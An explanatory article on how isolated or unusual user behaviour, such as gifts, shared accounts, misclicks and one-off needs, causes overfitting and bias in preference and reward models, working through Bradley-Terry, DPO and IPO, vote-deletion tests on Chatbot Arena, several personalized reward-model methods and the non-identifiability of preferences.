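# Overfitting and bias in models of user preference learned from isolated or unusual behaviour

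## What a model of a user's preferences is, and how odd behaviour enters it

A preference model predicts which of several options a person would choose or approve. Online shops use such models to fill a customer's home page, and streaming services use them to order their catalogues. An AI assistant needs one to tell whether "find me somewhere for dinner" calls for a steakhouse or a vegan café, and a household robot needs one to load the dishwasher the way its owner likes. Hardly anyone writes their preferences down for a machine, so the system has to work them out from what people do. But people also do many things that reveal little about their tastes, such as buying presents, pressing the wrong button, or renting a dinner jacket for one wedding.

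An act of that sort is an anomalous observation, meaning a recorded act that does not reflect what the person generally wants in situations of that kind. It can damage a preference model through overfitting or through bias. Overfitting means fitting the particulars of the observed data so closely that predictions on new cases get worse; it is mostly a trouble of small samples. Bias is a systematic error in one direction, which more data of the same kind does not remove. (The statistical term carries no suggestion of prejudice.)

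### What a system records and what it infers

Researchers divide the evidence into explicit and implicit feedback. People give explicit feedback when they state what they like, through star ratings, thumbs-up buttons or typed corrections. Implicit feedback is what a system logs of their behaviour, such as purchases, clicks, viewing time and the edits they make to an assistant's draft without comment. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants built on large language models, notes that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse, so designers frequently rely on behaviour instead.

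The step from behaviour to preference is a guess, and recommender researchers have long treated it as one. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a television recommender from anonymized viewing records alone. They pointed out that a purchase may be a gift, that the buyer may regret it, and that the viewer in front of a running television may be asleep. Their answer was to split each record into two numbers. Let $r_{ui}$ be the number of times user $u$ watched show $i$ in full, so that 0.7 means 70% of one showing. The inferred preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if $r_{ui}$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that inference is

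$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui},$$

and $\alpha = 40$ worked well in their experiments. One complete viewing therefore gets a confidence of 41, against 1 for a show the user never watched, and the fitting procedure penalizes errors in that proportion. The sleeping viewer's show gets 41 as well. Hu and his co-authors expected repetition to sort this out, since a one-time event can have many causes while a recurring one more probably reflects an opinion.

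Systems also weight signals by type. A purchase may count for more than a page view, as *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* (2018) notes. This is reasonable in general, but it also gives more weight to gifts, which may not reflect the buyer's own taste. A gift can also affect which other items are recommended. According to Amazon's help page *Recommendations*, the shop compares a customer's purchases and ratings with other customers' activity and bases its recommendations on that comparison. Someone who buys a boxed set of metal albums for someone else can therefore be recommended other things that metal fans buy.

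### Where the result ends up

The inferred preference can be stored in a score function, in text, or in the weights of a model, which are the numerical parameters that determine its output.

A score function assigns a number to each option for each person. In the television recommender, every user and every show has a short list of numbers, and the system predicts a preference by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A text profile or memory stores a sentence such as "enjoys heavy metal" in a file, and the system adds it to the language model's input when a request seems to call for it. The third possibility is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a new and usually much smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can leave them fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, so that a developer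 can keep a separate adapter for each user or task.

A wrong preference is easier to correct in a memory file, where a user can find the sentence and delete it, than in a model, where it is spread over millions of weights. Xu and colleagues similarly describe memory held inside the model as compact but hard to update, often requiring retraining.

Whether a user's preferences are held in a model's weights or in stored text also affects how they can influence behaviour in other domains. A domain is a class of situations treated as one for learning, such as cooking requests or work e-mail. If the same weights serve every domain, training on cooking conversations may change how the assistant writes to the user's employer. A change in behaviour outside the domain of the training data is called spillover, and fine-tuning on narrow data can produce it. With stored text, the corresponding fault is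 over-personalization, which means using personal information or an inferred preference where it does not belong.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Many preference models, including most of those used to train language models, rest on one formula. The Bradley-Terry model gives every option $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a person picks $i$ over $j$ at $i$'s share of the combined strength:

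$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns it into a score $r_i$ that can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

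In use, the formula runs backwards, from choices to scores. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and show it pairs of answers in which a person chose one and rejected the other. Training then reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. The outcome is a reward model: a preference model that gives each answer or action a numerical score, which developers use to train or steer an AI system. The textbook adds that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

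That advice concerns large pools of comparisons. A model of one person has far less data, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) lists scarce personal feedback first among the difficulties of building personalized reward models. Existing designs either give the model information about the user along with the request or give each user some parameters of their own. Either design may have only a handful of the user's choices to learn from.

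The formula also makes assumptions that odd behaviour violates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), a single score determines them, only score differences count, and comparisons are independent of one another. Real preferences often break these rules, according to the guide. The formula does allow for random errors, such as a slip of the thumb. If one option scores 3 points higher than another, it still predicts that the person will choose the lower-scoring one about one time in twenty. But a carefully chosen gift reflects the recipient's scores fairly accurately, so a model that treats the purchase as the buyer's own choice moves the buyer's scores towards the recipient's.

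### Four kinds of anomalous observation

The gift is an example of the most thoroughly documented kind of odd behaviour, in which someone else uses the account or the user acts on someone else's behalf. Shared accounts produce such behaviour constantly. Most recommender systems assume one user per account, according to *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019), but a family television has several. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) tried to find shared accounts from ratings alone. Among 54,000 Netflix users who had each rated more than 500 films, its method identified 4,072 (about 7.5%) with high confidence as several people. The figure is old, covers only heavy raters and leaves out any sharing that the method could not confirm.

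A one-off need is genuine and belongs to the user, but it is temporary. For example, someone who buys crutches after a fall has no lasting interest in crutches.

Another kind of odd behaviour is the slip or misclick, which can reasonably be grouped with acts that people meant at the time but would take back. A reader might click on a headline and then dislike the article. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) gives the example of a shopper who opens a product page out of curiosity, with no intention of buying. Such acts can be common. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) cites earlier research on news recommendation in which more than half of the clicks did not reflect readers' actual preferences. Purchases are firmer evidence, but *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021) observes that a large portion of online purchases end in a return or a bad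 review. An act can therefore be anomalous in relation to a person's preferences without standing out in the record.

The last kind of odd behaviour is the first sign of a real change. For example, a man with ten years of steakhouse bookings reserves a table at a vegetarian restaurant. He may have given up meat, but he may also be taking a vegetarian friend to dinner or have tapped the wrong restaurant in a list. The booking looks the same in each case, though later behaviour or asking him can show which it is. It is unusual only compared with his past. If he has changed, it is the best evidence available of what he will want next, and a system that discards every departure from habit will miss it.

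### A developer's own list of faults

Google has published an unusually concrete account of how these errors appear in one product, Personal Intelligence. This optional feature, launched in January 2026, lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the accompanying paper, explains that a person's emails and photos alone often exceed what the model can take in at once. The system therefore searches for relevant pieces and gives the model a selection, a technique Google calls "context packing". Google says it does not train Gemini directly on the inbox or photo library, though it does train on prompts and responses, and on summaries and inferences used in answering. In this product, then, a mistaken preference harms answers mainly through what the system retrieves and how the model interprets it.

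The paper's central example is a receipt for concert tickets. The model might infer that the user enjoys heavy metal and suggest nearby concerts, when the user bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother. Google reports seeing this confusion of one person with another in testing, and names shared household accounts as another source of it. A related error is treating a transaction record as a completed action. For example, the model recommends the next book in a series because the user bought the first, although the user returned it the next day.

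Google calls over-personalization "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Another, with a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and is shown only running socks. Other errors listed in the paper include missed life changes (such as suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner), confused dates, misread family relationships and incomplete retrieval. Corrections can also fail to take effect, as when a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and receives a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

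These statements deserve some trust because they come from a developer describing known faults in its own product, and a company gains little by inventing defects. But Venkatachary gives no rates, and most of the examples describe what the model "might" or "could" do, so they establish the types of error but not their frequency. Other researchers have since measured over-personalization directly. The feature's reach has meanwhile grown. Engadget's *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* reports that it came to free accounts in March and later to cars, and Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, announced in November that users of AI Mode in Google Search could connect Google Wallet and Drive. In the records a wallet holds, the person who pays is often not the person who benefits.

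The launch announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there out of love for a son who plays. The concert receipt is a single record, which a few later ticket purchases might well outweigh, but the golf photos are already a large sample. If confidence grew with the count, as it does in the television recommender, each weekend's new photos would increase the system's confidence in the same false conclusion. This error is bias, and correcting it requires a different kind of evidence. Woodward suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf", and Amazon's *Improve Your Recommendations* offers shoppers a similar remedy, a switch that excludes a gift from consideration. Both depend on the user noticing the error, and the steak example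 shows that even a plain statement may not be enough.

The harm an odd observation does depends on how much weight the system gives it, how the system interprets it, and how widely the system applies that interpretation. Any of these can go wrong on its own. The system misinterprets the golf photos, so they would mislead it even if it applied its conclusion only to sport. In the Australian itinerary, the system's inference about coffee is correct, and its only mistake is applying it too widely. The user who doesn't eat steak has said so clearly and in the right domain, but the system gives the statement too little weight.

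## How a few choices come to weigh too much

Designers of preference models rarely decide directly how much a single action should change the estimate of a person's preferences. That depends on the fitting procedure and the model's prior assumptions about people, as an example small enough to work by hand shows.

### One booking, one feature

Suppose a new user of a restaurant assistant has made only one choice. She had to choose between two restaurants with the same prices and at the same distance, and she booked the vegetarian one. The model scores a restaurant by multiplying a single feature, which is 1 if the restaurant is vegetarian and 0 otherwise, by a weight $w$ that represents how much she cares about that feature. The two scores differ by $w$, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the probability that she books the vegetarian restaurant is $\sigma(w)$.

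Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a formula, picks the weight that makes the recorded choices most probable. Here the probability keeps rising with the weight (at 10 it is already 0.99995), so no finite weight is best. If nothing limits the weight, the fitted model predicts from one booking that she will choose the vegetarian place every time, even if she was booking for a visiting friend.

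A prior prevents this. Let the model assume, before it has any data, that weights across people follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The fitting procedure then maximizes

$$\log \sigma(w) - \frac{w^2}{2s^2},$$

and setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

$$w = s^2\,(1 - \sigma(w)).$$

With a variance of 1, the weight is about 0.40, and the predicted probability that she repeats the choice is 0.60. With a variance of 100, which amounts to assuming that people may have very strong tastes, the weight is about 3.4 and the probability is 0.97. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption made before she used the app.

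Shrinkage means pulling an estimate based on little data towards a prior or a group average. The pull weakens as evidence accumulates. With a variance of 1, five vegetarian bookings in a row take the predicted probability to 0.76, and twenty take it to 0.89. Shrinkage doesn't correct bias, so if all twenty bookings were for the friend, the model is now as confidently wrong as the one with the golf photos.

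The centre of the prior need not be zero. If most customers lean towards steakhouses, so that the average weight is −2, the model starts by giving the vegetarian place a 12% chance, and her booking raises this only to 23%. Shrinkage towards a population protects newcomers from their own first slips. It also delays recognition of anyone who differs from the majority: with these numbers a real vegetarian has to make four consistent bookings before the model gives her even odds. (The same pull can work between one person's domains, say from restaurants to home cooking.)

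Now take a man with nine bookings, all at ordinary restaurants when a vegetarian one was on offer, who then books the vegetarian place once. Under the tight prior, centred on zero again, his predicted chance of choosing vegetarian goes from 17% to 22%. Under the loose one it goes from below 1% to 10%. The reason lies in the term $1 - \sigma(w)$ above. Each choice pulls on the weight in proportion to how improbable the model thought it was, so a choice predicted at 99% hardly pulls at all and its opposite pulls with almost full force. This is a sound rule when a surprise means the model was mistaken about the person. When the surprise is a gift, the rule gives the most influence to the least informative record. (All this supposes that the formula correctly links choice to preference, which is a separate question.)

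### A second feature that changed at the same time

Real options differ in more than one respect. Suppose the vegetarian restaurant also has a terrace, the other restaurant doesn't, and the woman cares only about the food. The model now has two weights to estimate from one booking. Nothing in the data separates the two features, so with a variance of 1 each gets the same weight, about 0.34. If she then chooses between two steakhouses, only one of which has a terrace, the model predicts a 58% chance that she will pick the one with the terrace, although terraces don't matter to her.

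The predicted probability that she repeats the original choice has also risen, from 0.60 to 0.66, though the evidence is still the same single booking. If ten features had changed together, each would get a weight of only 0.16, yet the probability would be 0.84. Each weight has its own prior, which keeps it small, but the sum of the weights can vary much more. Describing the options in more detail can therefore make a model's predictions more confident without any more evidence about the person.

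More bookings don't help as long as vegetarian places in the neighbourhood all have terraces. The data would have to include one without.

Machine-learning researchers call this fault causal confusion. Tien and colleagues (2022) studied it systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for simulated robots, on tasks such as reaching for a target, from comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. They generated the comparisons from each task's known true reward. They then added distractor features, which have no causal effect on the reward, introduced errors into the preference labels, and hid part of the robot's surroundings from the model. Each of these changes could make the learned reward worse.

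Reward models could reach very low error on held-out comparisons, the usual check, and still produce poor behaviour once a robot learned to maximize them. Held-out comparisons come from the same recordings as the training data, so a distractor that correlates with the true cause in one set also does so in the other. A robot that maximizes the learned reward moves beyond the situations in those recordings and finds states where the distractor is high and the true reward is low. By analogy, an assistant that only ranks familiar restaurants would be less exposed to this problem than one trained to seek whatever the preference model scores highest. The evidence comes from simulated robots, and the errors added to labels resemble accidental taps more than gift purchases, which all reflect someone else's taste.

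### When every recorded preference points the same way

The infinite weight is not confined to toy examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues (2023) in the paper of that name, trains a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model first. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before training. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, let

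$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

This gap measures how much further training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. DPO minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h),$$

where the constant $\beta$ is supposed to set how firmly the model stays near its frozen copy. It is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta h$ in place of the score difference. If all the recorded preferences between two answers agree, the loss goes on falling as $h$ grows, and it reaches its minimum only when the rejected answer has a probability of zero. A larger $\beta$ doesn't change that destination.

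Azar and colleagues (2023) pointed this out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, adding that small samples make unanimity likely even where the true preference is not extreme. Someone who would pick the first answer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of picking it three times out of three, and DPO then trains the model as if that person would always pick it. Azar and colleagues argue that the older method, which fits a reward model and then trains against it, is partly protected by accident, because in practice the reward model never fits the data that closely. Stopping the training early also limits the overfitting.

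Their own proposal, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithm with a square:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The loss is now smallest at a finite gap, $1/(2\tau)$, and increases beyond it. With $\tau = 0.1$ this target gap is 5, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 150. The two losses also have different targets when the evidence is mixed. If the records favour one answer 80% of the time and $\beta$ is also 0.1, the target gap is about 14 for DPO and 3 for IPO. At 99% agreement the targets are 46 and 4.9, and at full agreement DPO's is infinite while IPO's is 5.

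IPO therefore limits how much a handful of unanimous choices can influence the model, but it cannot distinguish mistaken choices from intended ones. A misclick gets a target of the same size as any other choice, but in the wrong direction, and a weak preference gets the same target as a strong one.

### Deleting votes to see what changes

Removing a few observations and refitting the model directly tests whether a result depends on them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did this with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model uses the votes to give each language model a score, which determines its rank. Deleting two of the 57,477 votes in one dataset (0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, both versions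 of GPT-4.

Testing the removal of every possible pair of votes would take more than 1.6 billion refits, and testing all larger subsets is infeasible. Huang and colleagues instead fit the model once on all the votes and use the slope of the fit to estimate, for each vote, how much the gap between two contenders would change if that vote counted slightly less. They delete the most influential votes, up to a chosen limit, then refit the model exactly on the rest. Because the refit is exact, any reversal it produces is real, although this method can miss reversals that a full search would find. The check took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

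The two decisive votes fit the pattern that surprising choices have more influence. In each, a version of GPT-4 lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other, and a stronger language model asked to review the votes labelled both choices atypical. The votes alone don't show whether the voters were careless or had good reasons.

Sample size explains little of this fragility. Among the datasets that Huang and colleagues compared, Chatbot Arena's top ranking was the easiest to change, although Chatbot Arena was larger than any of the other sets of votes on language models. Changing the top ranking in a set of just 278 tennis matches required removing six, or about 2%. For MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, it required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The gap between the leaders matters a great deal, because a narrow lead can be reversed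 by removing only a few results.

Deleting the votes that most affect a ranking is a far harsher test than deleting votes at random. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 trials out of 100, and in the other datasets it stayed first in every trial. The worst-case result also concerns a whole population's ranking, with two nearly equal models at the top, so it doesn't show that two odd clicks would overturn a well-supported estimate of one person's taste.

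The method still applies to one person, and it takes less computation because with ten choices a system can leave out each in turn without any approximation. For the man with nine ordinary bookings and one vegetarian one, under the loose prior, removing the vegetarian booking lowers his predicted chance of choosing vegetarian from 10% to below 1%, while removing any of the others raises it to 11%. A system could use this test to identify the most influential choice and then ask him about it. Deleting that choice automatically would be a mistake, since it may be the first sign of a real change in his preferences.

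### Fitting fewer numbers per person

If overfitting comes from having too many weights for too few choices, one remedy is to use fewer weights. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives every user the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers. A large language model receives the questionnaire, but not anyone's choices, and proposes 20 features on which the answers differ, such as how humorous they are. A smaller model scores every answer on every feature. The method then learns only 20 weights for each person, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options.

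A conventional reward model, in which training adjusts all the parameters of a language model for each user, overfit more than the 20-weight model. It reproduced more of the choices it had trained on but predicted new ones less accurately. On a role-playing dataset with 64 training questions per user, where guessing would get 33.3%, the conventional model reproduced 96.0% of the training choices and predicted 63.9% of new ones, while the 20-weight model reproduced 75.3% and predicted 69.4%. On a second dataset, about styles of explanation, with 50 training questions and a guessing rate of 25%, the conventional model reproduced 99.6% and predicted 72.0%, while the 20-weight model reproduced 80.6% and predicted 75.3%.

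These tests show robustness to few labels but don't cover unusual ones. GPT-4o invented the characters in the first dataset and made the users' choices in both, working from fixed descriptions such as a preference for short, humorous and child-friendly answers. Neither dataset includes choices made for someone else, such as buying a gift. The case of Grog, a half-orc barbarian, comes a little closer. His recorded choices fitted his character badly because the language model that wrote his options tends towards tactful behaviour and gave him only poor ones. After training on those choices, the system generated actions that a judging model rated better than them 70.7% of the time. The features apparently let the system learn that Grog favours more aggressive actions, even though the choices themselves were poor. But his choices were still more aggressive than the alternatives, as his character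 would suggest, whereas a gift may not reflect the buyer's own tastes.

Using few weights also doesn't solve the problem with the terrace. If the features are correlated across the questionnaire, the model still credits all of them for an unlucky choice.

### Borrowing from other people

The features need not come from a prompt. Several designs learn them from many users at once and then describe each person by a set of weights over the shared features, so that

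$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y).$$

Here each $\phi_k$ is a reward function shared by all users, perhaps one for brevity and one for warmth, and only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are specific to user $u$.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto and colleagues (2025) study how much data such a scheme needs. They derive a "probably approximately correct" bound, which guarantees that, with high probability, the error on new cases exceeds the error on the training data by no more than a stated margin. The margin depends on the number of training examples, as usual, and also on the number of people who supplied them. A million comparisons from ten people describe those ten precisely, but don't show whether the features that distinguish them would suit an eleventh. So where people disagree a lot, a developer with a fixed budget has reason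 to recruit more raters, not just collect more judgments from the same ones.

Bounds of this kind assume that the training data resemble the cases on which the model will later be judged. If one recorded purchase in ten is a gift, both in training and afterwards, a model with low error predicts gifts well too. The guarantee covers how well the model predicts recorded choices, whether or not those choices reflect the user's own preferences. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues vary the number of raters and how strongly they differ. The benefit of a personalized model increases with both, but neither variation tests the effect of anomalous labels.

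Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep the shared reward functions and add an estimate of how sure the system should be about the person. Their method, VRF, turns each past choice $i$ into a normal distribution with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and then combines them:

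$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

The system gives less weight to choices it rates as vague, and the uncertainty falls as choices accumulate. The user gets more weight on a shared reward function when the combined distribution is closer to the one that represents that function. Finally, VRF makes a prediction less confident when the functions relevant to the user disagree about the two answers being compared. It divides the average score difference by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance of the difference across the functions. An average difference of 3 would normally give a prediction of 95%, but with a variance of 9 it gives 80%.

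A gift may clash with a user's other choices, but the formula for $\sigma_u^2$ contains no term for disagreement between past choices. Two choices with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5, whether their means coincide or lie far apart. A small network assigns each variance from that choice alone, so it can discount a choice that looks vague but not one that clashes with the rest of the record. A clash does move the user's mean to somewhere between the shared functions, which spreads out the weights and makes the predictions less confident. This is better than confident error, but it also affects how the model interprets the person's genuine choices.

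Lee and colleagues tested VRF with between one and nine past pairs per new user, and it was the most accurate method at every size. Its lead over the best competitor was largest with a single pair, at 1.9 percentage points. The main real-world test used PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language-model answers. For users absent from training, VRF correctly predicted 61.6% of choices, against 60.2% for one reward model shared by everybody. Its stated confidence was also more accurate on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted probability and actual success fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points, but the gap widened slightly on one of the two versions of a dataset of Reddit summaries. The tests vary the number of labels and how uncertain the system is about a user, but they don't corrupt any labels.

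### A better place to start

A different way to limit what a few choices can do is to begin from a good guess and take only a short step away from it. *One Adapts to Any* calls its version Meta Reward Modeling, or MRM. It too uses weights over shared reward functions, just two of them in the main experiments. During training it repeatedly takes a user, adjusts the weights slightly on a small part of that user's data, and measures the error on the rest. It then changes the common starting weights $w_0$, and the shared functions, so that the same adjustment would have worked better. A new user begins at $w_0$ and gets one or a few steps,

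$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_u(w_0),$$

where $L_u$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on that person's choices and $\alpha$ the size of the step.

This is shrinkage without an explicit prior. In the restaurant example, one step can move the weight by at most $\alpha$ per booking, however surprising the booking is, so the weight can't reach the infinite solution. Removing the learned starting point lowered accuracy on new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. The best version of MRM reached 65.2% on these users, compared with 64.2% for a single shared model. On the Reddit summaries, with 50 pairs from each new user, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%.

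MRM's training could make odd behaviour count for more, because it gives extra weight to "hard-to-learn" users, the ones with the largest remaining errors. This is meant to keep the model from neglecting people with uncommon tastes. The multiplier is $\sigma((L - t)/0.5)$, where $L$ is the user's loss and $t$ is a threshold in the middle of the group. A user whose loss is 1 above the threshold gets about seven times as much weight per unit of loss as one whose loss is 1 below it. But a large error can come from an unusual taste or from a shared account, and *One Adapts to Any* describes these users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". The weighting did raise accuracy a little, including for the worst-served tenth of users, so it did no net harm on these data. The paper's experiments vary the number of labels, and it leaves learning from noisy behavioural signals to future work.

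### Writing past choices into the weights

The simplest way to personalize a reward model is to put the user's past comparisons in its input and have it infer the user's preferences from them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the predictions of such models depend very little on which answers the user preferred. When they reversed the labels on the selected past comparisons, about 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the comparisons, since removing them from the input sharply reduced accuracy in training, but they seemed to rely on other cues, such as the topics the user had asked about.

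The proposed remedy, P-TTT, changes a small part of the network for each user when the system is in use (hence "test-time training"). For each past pair it updates a matrix of weights by

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top,$$

where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, $v$ is a direction linked to higher reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The update needs no repeated optimization, and the past pairs no longer have to be in the input afterwards. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

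Unlike the Bradley-Terry fit, this rule does not weight a choice by how surprising it is. A choice that contradicts all earlier ones changes the matrix no more than an expected choice of similar size, so a single gift among ten choices cancels roughly one genuine choice. However, the rule does not mark the gift as doubtful, and its changes do not level off as similar choices accumulate. A model that has learned to follow the labels will also follow false ones, so they mislead it more than a model that barely uses labels. The reversal test uses wrong labels, but it measures whether predictions move, not how accurate they remain with one false label among many true ones.

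| Method | What it fits for each person | Data from each person | Accuracy on new choices | Labels in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaST (Thonet and colleagues) | 20 weights | 64 or 50 questions | 69.4% and 75.3%, against 63.9% and 72.0% for a full reward model | Few, chosen by GPT-4o |
| VRF (Lee and colleagues) | A distribution, converted into weights | About 10 pairs (PRISM) | 61.6%, against 60.2% for a shared model | Few |
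| MRM (*One Adapts to Any*) | 2 weights | About 3 dialogues (PRISM) | 65.2%, against 64.2% for a shared model | Few |
| P-TTT (Wang and colleagues) | Changes to part of the network | A few past pairs | Up to 5.85 points above earlier methods | Reversed, to see whether predictions change |

The methods can't be ranked by their published scores. VRF and MRM both report results on PRISM, but they start from language models of very different size, and their shared baselines differ by about four points, more than either method gains by personalizing. Those gains are also small in absolute terms. With only a few dialogues per person, personalizing badly can be worse than not personalizing at all. In the MRM experiments, two earlier methods that fit separate parameters for each person scored 61.5% and 63.0% on PRISM, while a shared model that ignored who was choosing scored 64.4%. In Lee's tests,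 only one of the two fell below the shared model, and only slightly.

Even MRM predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly for the worst-served tenth of new users, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this is luck, because each user had so few test choices that a tenth of them were bound to score badly. Some of these users may have rare tastes, and others may have recorded choices that don't reflect their tastes. An accuracy score can't distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that every recorded choice reflects the user's tastes.

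## Telling a preference from an accident

To allow for gifts and mistakes, a preference model needs an estimate of how often people do something for a reason other than liking it. For the concert receipt in Google's paper on Gemini, suppose that 10% of an assistant's users are fans of the band, and that 30% of fans buy tickets, as do 5% of other users, usually as a present. Out of 1,000 users, 30 of the 100 fans and 45 of the 900 others would buy tickets, so the chance that a given receipt belongs to a fan is 30 in 75, or 40%.

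A designer who thought gifts almost impossible might set the second probability at 0.001. The model would then expect about one purchase from the 900 others, and the same receipt would give a 97% chance of a fan. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where the difference comes from:

$$\frac{P(\text{fan}\mid\text{receipt})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{receipt})} = \frac{P(\text{fan})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{receipt}\mid\text{fan})}{P(\text{receipt}\mid\text{other})}.$$

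The first fraction on the right is 1 to 9 in both cases. The second is 6 if one non-fan in twenty buys tickets and 300 if one in a thousand does, and the receipt doesn't show which figure is right.

A second receipt does not always make it more likely that the buyer is a fan. If the two purchases were independent, it would raise the odds sixfold again and bring the chance to 80%. But someone who bought tickets for a brother last year still has the same brother. If that person buys again with probability 0.3, just as a fan would, the second receipt adds no information and the chance stays at 40%. If the present has become a yearly tradition and the probability is 0.6, the chance falls to 25%. Hu and his co-authors expected repetition to separate real opinions from one-time events, but it does so only when each repeat could have had a different cause.

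A record of another kind can do more. Suppose that in any month 80% of fans and 10% of other people play the band's music. If the buyer of one pair of tickets has played none of it, the chance of a fan drops from 40% to 13%. The brother's taste explains the tickets, but it doesn't explain what the buyer listens to alone. (Even a confirmed fan leaves open which feature of the concert mattered, the same difficulty as with the restaurant's terrace.)

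### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

The probabilities above are invented, and it is natural to hope that a system could learn the real ones by watching people for long enough. It can't do so from behaviour alone. A common way to allow for error puts a constant $b$ into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(b\,(r_i - r_j)\big).$$

A large $b$ describes someone who nearly always picks the option they like better, and $b = 0$ describes someone who picks at random. Only the product of $b$ and the score difference affects the prediction. The model therefore predicts the same bookings for a man who mildly prefers steakhouses and chooses carefully as for one who strongly prefers them and chooses carelessly. It also predicts the same bookings for a man who dislikes steakhouses and reliably picks what he dislikes, because reversing the sign of both $b$ and the scores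 leaves the product unchanged. This last explanation is absurd, but the bookings provide no evidence against it, however many there are.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planning algorithm, which turns those wants into actions, including mistaken ones. They prove that many different pairs of reward function and planning algorithm produce exactly the same behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, though it does help with some better-known ambiguities in inferring rewards.

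Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Mindermann and Armstrong show that a reasonable preference for simplicity fails here too, because it cannot separate the true pair from others that lead to high regret, meaning that an assistant acting on them would serve the person very badly. Some wrong answers are even simpler than the true one. For example, "He wants nothing and just does these things" is shorter than a full list of a man's tastes and all the ways he fails to act on them.

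The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* draws a comparison with physics. It argues that if two theories make identical predictions, no observation will ever change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either. The same is true for a shop that only forecasts sales. But the choice matters for an assistant that spends its user's money, because "he loves steak" and "he hates steak and always chooses badly" predict the same orders but call for opposite bookings.

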